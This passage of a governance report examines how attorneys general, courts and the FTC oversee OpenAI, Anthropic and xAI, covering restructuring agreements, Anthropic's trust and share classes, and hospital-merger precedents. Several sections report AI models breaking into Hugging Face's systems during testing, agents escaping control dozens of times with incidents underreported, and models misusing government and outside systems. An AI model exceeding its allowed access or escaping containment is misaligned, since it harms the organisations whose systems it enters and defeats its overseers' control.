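The third row matters most for oversight, because an attorney general's special authority covers the charity and extends to the business only as far as the charity controls it. Under the December plan, Bonta could still have asked how the charity spent its dividends, but he could no longer have used charity law to ask why the company had released a particular model.

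The attorneys general of California and Delaware were already investigating. California's, Bonta, began his inquiry around the spring of 2024, judging by his office's count of a year and a half. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, opened hers on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. She hired independent lawyers and an investment bank to study the deal.

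A coalition that included the San Francisco Foundation pressed Bonta to go further and stop investors from gaining more than $300 billion in charitable assets, according to the foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the charity's assets were mainly its stake in the company, which had never been diverted. The two positions are far apart because the coalition treated the business as something the charity owned, while OpenAI counted only what the charity would receive after investors and employees had taken their share.

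On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the planned separation and announced that the charity would keep control. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also cited its discussions with them and advice from civic leaders. Neither official would have had a say in who appoints a company's directors under consumer or antitrust law. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of charity status increasing scrutiny.

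OpenAI argued that it had to change its structure to raise enough money to compete. Its lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to invest on such unfamiliar terms, and that those who did invest had demanded a change. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI couldn't keep up, the argument went, companies with no charitable purpose would build the most powerful AI. But this argument would justify almost any concession investors asked for, so it can't settle how much control the charity could safely give up.

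The charity did better financially than it would have under the December plan as reported. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, at a company valuation of $500 billion. The 9% to 19% under discussion in January 2025 would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion at that valuation. In exchange, the charity lost its claim to all profit above the caps, and Not For Private Gain called it unlikely that the new stake made up for that. It also raised the concern that the extra shares the charity would get if the price rose tenfold give it a reason to favour speed.

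The review also gave the two officials influence over other subjects. After parents blamed ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide, Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about children's safety, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Any attorney general can send such a letter, but OpenAI was unusual in also waiting for the senders' decision on its reorganisation. In its final agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

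### The letter to California's governor

On August 11, 2025, while both reviews were unfinished and California's legislature was considering AI safety rules, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

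OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on tests of its models. If California had required developers to report dangerous incidents, and a federal agreement covered only tests for national security risks, a developer with that agreement would have satisfied California's requirement without reporting any incidents.

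Lehane argued that overlapping rules waste effort, that federal agencies can test models using secret information that a state doesn't have, and that Chinese companies would ignore state law. He also asked California to spare smaller developers. He described OpenAI as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity".

That description was incomplete. The charity was a nonprofit, but the business that built and sold ChatGPT had investors, and California's rules would mostly affect the business. Altman had been more exact in a letter to employees that May, when he called OpenAI "a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit". Lehane used the nonprofit label to vouch for the company's motives. He did not use it to ask for special treatment, since any developer that signed the same agreements would have benefited.

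The appeal doesn't seem to have achieved much. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month, and OpenAI had to publish a safety framework to comply with it. OpenAI has since changed direction in its lobbying, and after the Hugging Face incident it urged Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. It still puts the mission first in its public arguments, including the policy agenda it published in June (OpenAI, 2026). Its agreements with the attorneys general don't require its lobbying to serve the mission ahead of shareholders, an omission that Not For Private Gain regretted.

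### What the restructuring agreements require

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) and the charity signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025. Bonta agreed not to object to the reorganisation, and Jennings issued a statement with similar conditions the next day. The table lists the main terms of the California agreement.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
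| Control | The charity appoints the company's directors through special Class N shares, and must approve any change to the mission or sale of major assets | The charity's board may give up the shares |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The agreement doesn't define "safety and security" |
| Safety committee | A committee of the charity's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds allow it | A 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published sets out the committee's powers |
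| Directors | Within a year, at least two directors sit only on the charity's board, and a majority of the company's directors are independent | The company's board judges who is independent |
| Reports and meetings | A public report at least yearly, quarterly meetings between company executives and the attorney general's office, and twice-yearly meetings with the charity's directors | The report need only show progress toward the mission |
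| Notice | 21 days' written warning before the charity consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | The attorney general has no veto |
| Costs | The charity pays for the attorney general's outside experts and other review costs | Covers only the transactions that need notice |

The rule on safety decisions departs furthest from ordinary company law. Suppose delaying a model by two months for more tests would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors of another PBC could weigh that loss against the public benefit, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss to shareholders. They may still consider harm to the mission. OpenAI's Charter, which the agreement requires the company to publish as its guiding principles, states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective. A director could therefore argue in good faith against the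 delay because losing $2 billion would help a less careful rival.

The charity's control through Class N shares is also slightly weaker than it looks, because a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The charity held 26% of the shares in October 2025, so if each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about nine in ten of the remaining votes to remove a director without its support. Microsoft held roughly 27% and could have blocked a removal by siding with the charity. The charity would also choose the replacements, since other shareholders can't appoint directors.

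The agreement is binding and neither side can end it alone, but it sets no fine for a breach. Bonta would have to take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. His office spent a year and a half reviewing the reorganisation but would have three weeks' notice to decide whether to challenge another. Because the charity pays only for reviews of transactions, the state would have to pay for any expert it hired to examine how the company tests its models.

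### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had donated to OpenAI in its early years and later founded a rival, xAI, sued over its move to a for-profit structure. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI had breached. OpenAI denied the claim and accused him of harassing a competitor. In February 2025 he also bid $97.4 billion for the charity, and OpenAI dismissed the offer as a ploy.

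Musk named Bonta as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and in early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Musk also applied to be a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused that April. Bonta was conducting his own investigation and had reason not to lend the state's authority to a competitor, so the refusal isn't good evidence of leniency. But it shows how much depends on one official when few other people can enforce a charity's duties.

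Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed a charitable trust. An ordinary company would not have faced that claim. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. But OpenAI's directors had to testify in public, and much of what outsiders know about how the charity supervises the company comes from that trial.

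### The first year under the agreements

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee and sits only on the charity's board. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review, and the company hadn't pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which is usually critical, counted this as evidence that the committee uses its powers. OpenAI hasn't published how many models the committee reviewed or what worried it in the two cases, which would be more informative.

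Kolter's examples all concerned releases, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Even careful review of every model before release could not have prevented that. The agreement also lets the committee oversee how the company develops models, but it isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the incident.

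The agreements could add most to ordinary law in overseeing internal testing. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework covers models that it uses internally. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, largely covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the second framework but not the first. The duty to put the mission first applies to safety decisions about both internal and released models, so an attorney general could use it to question a reckless internal test. Critics complained that OpenAI hadn't updated the voluntary framework since April 2025, despite planning yearly reviews. In August 2026 the company promised to revise it and to slow some training in the meantime.

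OpenAI met the requirement for a second independent director on September 9, 2026, ahead of a late October deadline, when Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the charity's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the charity's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. The other two can't outvote them, but on safety the safety committee's membership matters more than the balance of the full board, because the committee can halt a release. Sitting on both boards helps directors know what the company is doing, but their duties can conflict, and the company's own compliance officer provides part of the yearly training on handling those conflicts.

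Some of these directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. A congressional committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The attorneys general would have had the same reasons to ask about any company preparing to go public.

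The charity has few people to supervise the company. As of September 2026 it had no chief executive, and it had made its first full-time hires only that March. The company must provide the staff and resources the charity reasonably needs, and if they disagree, the charity's board decides. But the contract isn't public, and nearly everyone on that board also answers to the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the charity as a grantmaking organisation. If the charity sees itself that way, its power over safety may be mainly formal, although Kolter's testimony about the delays suggests otherwise.

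The OpenAI Foundation's grants are small next to its wealth. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, or about 0.5% of that. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out 5%, or $10 billion. That rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it is a public charity, and it can't quickly sell shares in an unlisted company. It has promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, which would take 25 years at the planned rate, though OpenAI described the plans as a start. Bonta or Jennings could ask why the Foundation isn't spending faster, while nobody in government can ask Meta the same about its charitable giving.

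Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety because neither mission mentions it. Earlier tax returns included safety in the mission, but a tax return doesn't set a charity's legal purpose, and the California agreement preserves the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general can also enforce the separate rule on safety decisions, which is more specific than a single word in a mission statement.

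### The state cases of 2026

At the start of June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to GigaLaw's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT*. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also named Altman as a defendant. He alleged that they had marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding its risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Deceptive-practices claims like these work the same way against any company.

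The investigation by 42 state attorneys general that month examined similar issues. Dozens of states had sued Meta over child safety in 2023, so neither action looks unusually gentle or harsh. The same is true of the demands that the Federal Trade Commission sent to both OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

California's case is the most useful test, because Bonta supervises the charity and signed the agreement with it. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued the charity and the company on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

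OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Other developers did have incidents, though critics judged OpenAI's the most serious.

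Charity status seems to have played little part in the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI, which relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint's caption cites no charity law, and its opening paragraphs describe OpenAI as a business that put growth before safety, without mentioning the duties of a charity or the October 2025 agreement. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of charity law could in principle support a claim under it, but the Attorney General's main allegations are that OpenAI endangered and misled the public.

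General law may offer better remedies. The agreement provides for no fines, whereas the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. A claim under the agreement would also require Bonta to prove what the directors had considered when they made a safety decision, while a claim of deception can rest on what OpenAI told the public.

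In the agreement, OpenAI promised Attorney General Bonta's office quarterly meetings with executives and "timely information" about its operations. Yet Bonta needed subpoenas to investigate, and he alleges that the company answered them with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a year of added supervision did not give him a reliable view of how the company tests its models.

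The 2025 agreement expressly reserves all of the California attorney general's rights, including his powers over charities, so he could still take the OpenAI Foundation to court if he believed its directors had neglected its mission.

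## Anthropic, xAI and the law of public benefit corporations

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general can ask about its mission as Bonta and Jennings asked about OpenAI's. Its legal commitment to humanity rests on Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations (PBCs) and a private trust that the company designed. The statute frees directors from some shareholder pressure but does not assign any public official to check how they use that freedom.

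### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, but the statute doesn't set how much weight each gets. A board could therefore comply whether it delayed a model for safety or released it for revenue.

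A director satisfies this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Directors who read their safety team's warnings and released the model anyway, because a rival was about to release a similar one, would very likely satisfy the duty. They might breach it if they never asked for the safety results, because their decision would not be informed.

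Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director who stands to gain millions from an early release can still count as disinterested. A director with no conflict who fails to balance the three interests hasn't acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones, so shareholders who won a case about the balance could usually get a court order but no money from the directors.

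Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the named benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is for humanity, so everyone has an interest in it, but nobody can sue on that ground. To sue over how directors balance the benefit against other interests, even a shareholder needs 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Ordinary companies have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. Delaware's threshold once covered only derivative suits, as shown in Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), but it now covers every kind of suit over that balance. A small shareholder can still sue over other wrongs, such as self-dealing.

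A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report covers the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board picks both the objectives and the standards. The certificate may require the company to publish the report or get an outside certification, but the statute doesn't. The lack of a publication requirement matters mainly for unlisted PBCs, since a report that a listed company sends to many thousands of shareholders won't stay private.

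There is little evidence about how well PBCs comply. Delaware doesn't collect the reports, so researchers can't easily count how many companies send them. Some other states require similar companies to publish theirs, but when the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for them in the mid-2010s, he found them for fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked. No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for getting the balance wrong. Directors may be behaving well, but a lenient standard that only investors can enforce would produce few cases even if they weren't.

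### Who could sue over an unsafe release

Suppose Anthropic released a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, and the model damaged a hospital's computers. Far more investors could sue than before the company went public. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. At the initial price of $83 a share, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, an investor would need about 24,100 shares to reach the $2 million threshold. A 2% stake would require roughly 340 million shares, worth $28 billion, based on the report by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company.

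| Who objects | Can they sue over the balance? | What else could they do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital | No | Sue for damages, as it could sue any company |
| A member of the public | No | Sue only if personally harmed |
| A shareholder with $10,000 of shares | Only by joining others who together hold $2 million | Sell, or sue if the company misled investors |
| A pension fund with $5 million of shares | Yes | Vote, although the founders hold a majority of votes |
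| Anthropic's trust, with one special share | Probably not | Remove the directors it elected |
| A state attorney general | No | Use consumer protection and other general laws |

The pension fund can sue but may not want to, because it gained $250,000 if the early release raised the share price by 5%. It would have more reason to complain if the directors had held the model back, but then the statute would protect the directors, because it lets them give up profit for the named benefit.

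Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay an example of that protection. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors' advisers thought it was worth, the directors had little choice but to accept, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a PBC could have taken that concern into account. The form therefore reduces shareholders' power to discipline directors. Whether this harms the public depends on how shareholders would have used that power, and shareholders of an AI developer would probably have pushed for speed at least as often as for caution.

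### Anthropic's trust

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledged that the PBC form permits directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. It considered this inadequate, so it created a trust whose trustees elect part of the board. Most trusts are run for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has no such beneficiaries, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains. Its terms can be enforced by Anthropic and groups of long-standing shareholders, who are largely the people the Trust is supposed to restrain.

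Four of the five trustees' seats were filled in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

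They hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), and serve one-year terms. The trustees choose their own successors.

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by early October it had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Because the Trust's fourth seat was vacant, its directors made up half of the sitting board instead of the majority it was entitled to elect, and the chief executive could break a tie.

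Anthropic's trustees can't stop a release themselves. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can remove the directors they elected, give advice, and receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly. OpenAI's directors must also ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, while Anthropic's directors weigh them against other interests.

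Outsiders can't fully check how the Trust's terms can change because Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement. The company has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation that applied before the share sale, which required the Trust's agreement to convert its special shares into ordinary ones. The power must therefore be in the unpublished agreement.

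The share sale added two more special classes of stock. Anthropic described the result to investors as a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote at most | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
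| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single special share outvotes all the public's shares on general matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders hold about 240 million shares each and together own roughly 10% of the company. If most of them can't agree how to vote the special share, its votes follow the public's. The special share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, but the Trust's share never expires.

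Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. It also qualifies as a "controlled company", so Nasdaq's rules don't require a majority of its directors to be independent. Companies without a public mission can have the same arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, which leaves its other shareholders with about as little say as Anthropic's. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

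### The arguments over the Trust

Anthropic's case for the Trust is that people with no shares can judge a costly safety decision more impartially than investors or managers. That fits the economic argument about incentives. If delaying a model cost the company $10 billion in value, a founder who owned 1.4% of it would lose about $140 million on paper, and a trustee would lose nothing. The Trust also makes it harder for Anthropic to stop being a PBC, because under Delaware law directors must propose a change to the certificate before shareholders vote on it, and the Trust elects most of the directors.

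Critics object that the Trust may not be able to use its power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders opposed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque. After reading the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees who stood to profit from the company overcame the charity's board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in overruling the Trust by voting their special shares, without making such a threat.

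Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI research. This doesn't disqualify them, since they choose directors and don't review test results, but it makes them depend more on what the company says about its risks.

Another critic, the law professor Jesse Fried, fears that guardians of a mission will be too powerful. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Ben & Jerry's later decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings, worth almost $1 billion in total. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", whatever the damage to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. He called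 the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that no one would copy it.

These criticisms are compatible, because the Trust could be weak against the founders and employees but strong against public shareholders. The best evidence of its power would be a costly decision that directors chosen by the Trust forced on the company, and Anthropic appears to have published no example. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure, and Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

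### How xAI dropped its PBC status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 under the state's version of the PBC form. Nevada's requirements are stricter than Delaware's on paper. The state required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

xAI gave up its public benefit corporation (PBC) status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It made no announcement, and the press reported the change only the following year, after journalists found it in state records. Two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation for about a year before letting it go ahead. Unlike a charity, a PBC can give up its legal form with a filing that no official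 notices.

Comparing oversight of xAI before and after it gave up public benefit corporation status shows almost nothing about the effect of that status. The company was about a year old at the time, and its chatbot, Grok, had been available for about six months. Officials also probably didn't know about the change, so it is unlikely to have led them to treat xAI more strictly. The episode suggests that the label by itself had attracted little attention from officials.

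Delaware makes it almost as easy to give up public benefit status. Until 2020 it required a two-thirds vote, but the current statute sets no special threshold. A listed company like Anthropic would at least have to tell its shareholders, and therefore the public, that it planned to give up the status.

### Did officials treat the mission-driven developers differently?

Actions that cover several companies at once allow the fairest comparison available, because the same officials looked at the same subject at the same time. The table shows three such actions.

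| Action | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025: letter on child safety from 44 attorneys general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the harshest criticism | Yes |
| September 2025: FTC orders for information on companion chatbots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2026: FTC demands over safety incidents | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |

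In August 2025, the attorneys general wrote to about a dozen companies, including charity-controlled, PBC and ordinary developers, to warn that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. They criticised Meta most sharply because the press had revealed internal rules that had let its chatbots flirt with minors.

The FTC's 2025 orders didn't include Anthropic, but an ordinary company with the same products would probably have been left out too. The agency was studying chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers, and Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18 or sell a companion product.

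The FTC's October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with a legally binding mission, are evidence against the view that mission-driven status reduces oversight. The FTC could pursue both because each business operates for profit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are requests for evidence and not findings of wrongdoing.

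The request for marketing material matters most for a developer with a mission, since its public promises make a deception case easier to bring.

Still, five companies are too few to show a pattern. If the FTC had picked two of the five at random, it would have picked this pair one time in ten. The choice wasn't random either, because the incidents differed. OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Anthropic's models had used government systems in a way that a White House task force called "fraudulent". The task force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, responded by requiring every developer to report such incidents. Meta is the ordinary company most comparable to Anthropic, because its models had also got into other organisations' systems, but its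 incidents may have been less serious.

The number of users a developer has also affects how much oversight it gets. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. They would have had less reason to sue a developer with few young users, whatever its legal form.

### Hostility and politics

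A stated mission can also provoke officials and competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, but that law's strictest duties fall on large developers like Anthropic and spare most start-ups. This weakens the accusation but does not refute it, because a reputation for safety may still help a company sell its products.

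Musk and xAI made a similar complaint about OpenAI in court, calling its "abuse" of nonprofit status "fundamentally anticompetitive", according to MLex's *OpenAI 'abuse' of nonprofit status in US 'fundamentally anticompetitive,' Musk says*. As a competitor, xAI had an obvious motive to say so, and it had itself adopted and then dropped a public-benefit form.

Anthropic's principles also brought it into conflict with the federal government. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon went to court. In June 2026 it temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models after a disagreement with the administration over cybersecurity, according to 杨 in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese report on Bernanke's appointment. An ordinary company that set the same limits could have faced the same dispute,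 but one without a mission might have been less likely to set them. Anthropic's mission may therefore have indirectly increased government pressure on it.

Meta's relations with the administration were better. Duball reported that Zuckerberg circulated an early version of the safety commitments that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The pledge was nonbinding, and Meta, an ordinary company, had more influence over it than its lack of a mission would suggest. Signing the pledge didn't protect OpenAI or Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC was investigating them a day later.

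Political relations or the seriousness of the incidents could therefore explain why the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and not to Meta. The two explanations are hard to separate because the administration's anger at Anthropic partly came from those incidents. Knowing why the FTC left out Meta, Google and xAI would help, but it hasn't published its reasons.

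## Conditions imposed on earlier nonprofit deals, and what they suggest for AI labs

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise in return for promises. State officials have made similar deals with hospitals and health insurers since the 1990s, and some are old enough for researchers to check whether the promises were kept.

### Mission Health and other supervised mergers

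A certificate of public advantage (COPA) is a state's permission for hospitals to merge despite antitrust law. Officials grant one if they expect the benefits to outweigh the loss of competition, and they usually limit the hospitals' prices or profits. The merger is then exempt from federal antitrust law, but only if the state has clearly chosen regulation over competition and actively supervises the hospitals. A COPA therefore replaces antitrust scrutiny with state supervision. FTC staff (2022) counted ten approved mergers, seven of which joined the only two general hospitals in their area.

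Asheville, North Carolina, had two hospitals, Mission and St. Joseph's, on the same street. Hall (2024), in *Mission Hospital’s Decision to Sell to HCA*, writes that St. Joseph's was struggling financially and that employers feared insurers would leave one hospital out of their plans. The state let the two cooperate from 1995 and merge fully in 1998. It capped the merged hospital's costs, profit margin and number of doctors, and set the make-up of its board. Officials wanted, among other things, to keep out-of-state for-profit chains from buying the hospitals.

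One study in the FTC's review found that Mission's prices still increased by at least 20% more than similar hospitals' between 1996 and 2008. Another put the average increase at 25% through 2015. An economist the state hired in 2011 described how hard it is to write limits that a hospital can't evade. Suppose a cap holds a hospital group's profit to 5% of revenue, and its main hospital earns $45 million on $500 million, or 9%. If the group buys small hospitals that break even on revenue of $400 million, its overall margin falls to 5%, and it complies without cutting prices.

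Accountants hired by the state also reviewed Mission's compliance for 2007 to 2011, and Mission said the review confirmed that it delivered care efficiently, according to Hendersonville Lightning's *Mission says report confirms efficient health care delivery*. But accountants can check only whether a hospital obeys its limits, not what a competing hospital would have charged patients.

Mission then lobbied to end the supervision. It argued that this would let it compete with larger systems elsewhere in the region, while critics replied that it still held a large share of the market (Becker's Hospital Review, *North Carolina's Mission Health to state lift competition regulations*). The legislature repealed the COPA law in 2015, and supervision ended in September 2016. Prices then rose by at least 38% before any for-profit chain bought the hospital. Hall found no convincing reason for the repeal.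 Fuse Brown (2019) warned in *To Oversee or Not to Oversee* that hospitals could use a COPA as a slow route to an unregulated monopoly.

The table gives the FTC's summary of the price studies. Each compares the merged hospital with similar ones.

| Hospital | Main limits | Prices under supervision | Prices after supervision ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission, North Carolina | Costs and profit margin | Up 20% to 25% | Up at least 38% |
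| Benefis, Montana | Revenue | Much like similar hospitals' | Up at least 20% |
| Southern Maine, bought by MaineHealth | Profit margin and expenses | Up 8% to 13%, possibly by chance | Up almost 50% |
| Maine Medical Center, MaineHealth's main hospital | None | Up 38% | Up 62% |
| Palmetto, South Carolina | Rates and revenue | Rose no faster than similar hospitals' | Supervision loosened but continued |

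Supervision seems to have worked in Montana until the legislature ended it, at the hospital's urging and over the attorney general's objections. In Maine, the state imposed conditions only on the hospital that MaineHealth bought, and the large price rise came at the hospital without conditions. Palmetto still had local competitors, and they may have held down its prices more than the state did.

The FTC isn't a neutral reviewer, since COPAs remove mergers from its authority, and the studies cover only a few hospitals. But prices rose sharply at all three hospitals where supervision ended.

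### Ballad Health

Ballad Health formed in 2018 from the two largest hospital systems in northeast Tennessee, and it also serves southwest Virginia. It defends the merger as a rescue, saying that one hospital in the region had already closed and others were in financial trouble (Ballad Health, 2022). The FTC's staff doubt such claims, and wrote that the hospitals in the last four COPA mergers the agency had investigated could have stayed independent.

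Tennessee imposed much more detailed terms than North Carolina had. Ballad had to keep price increases in line with an inflation measure, spend an extra $308 million over ten years on services such as mental health and rural care, and keep its rural hospitals open. A state-appointed monitor reports on Ballad every year.

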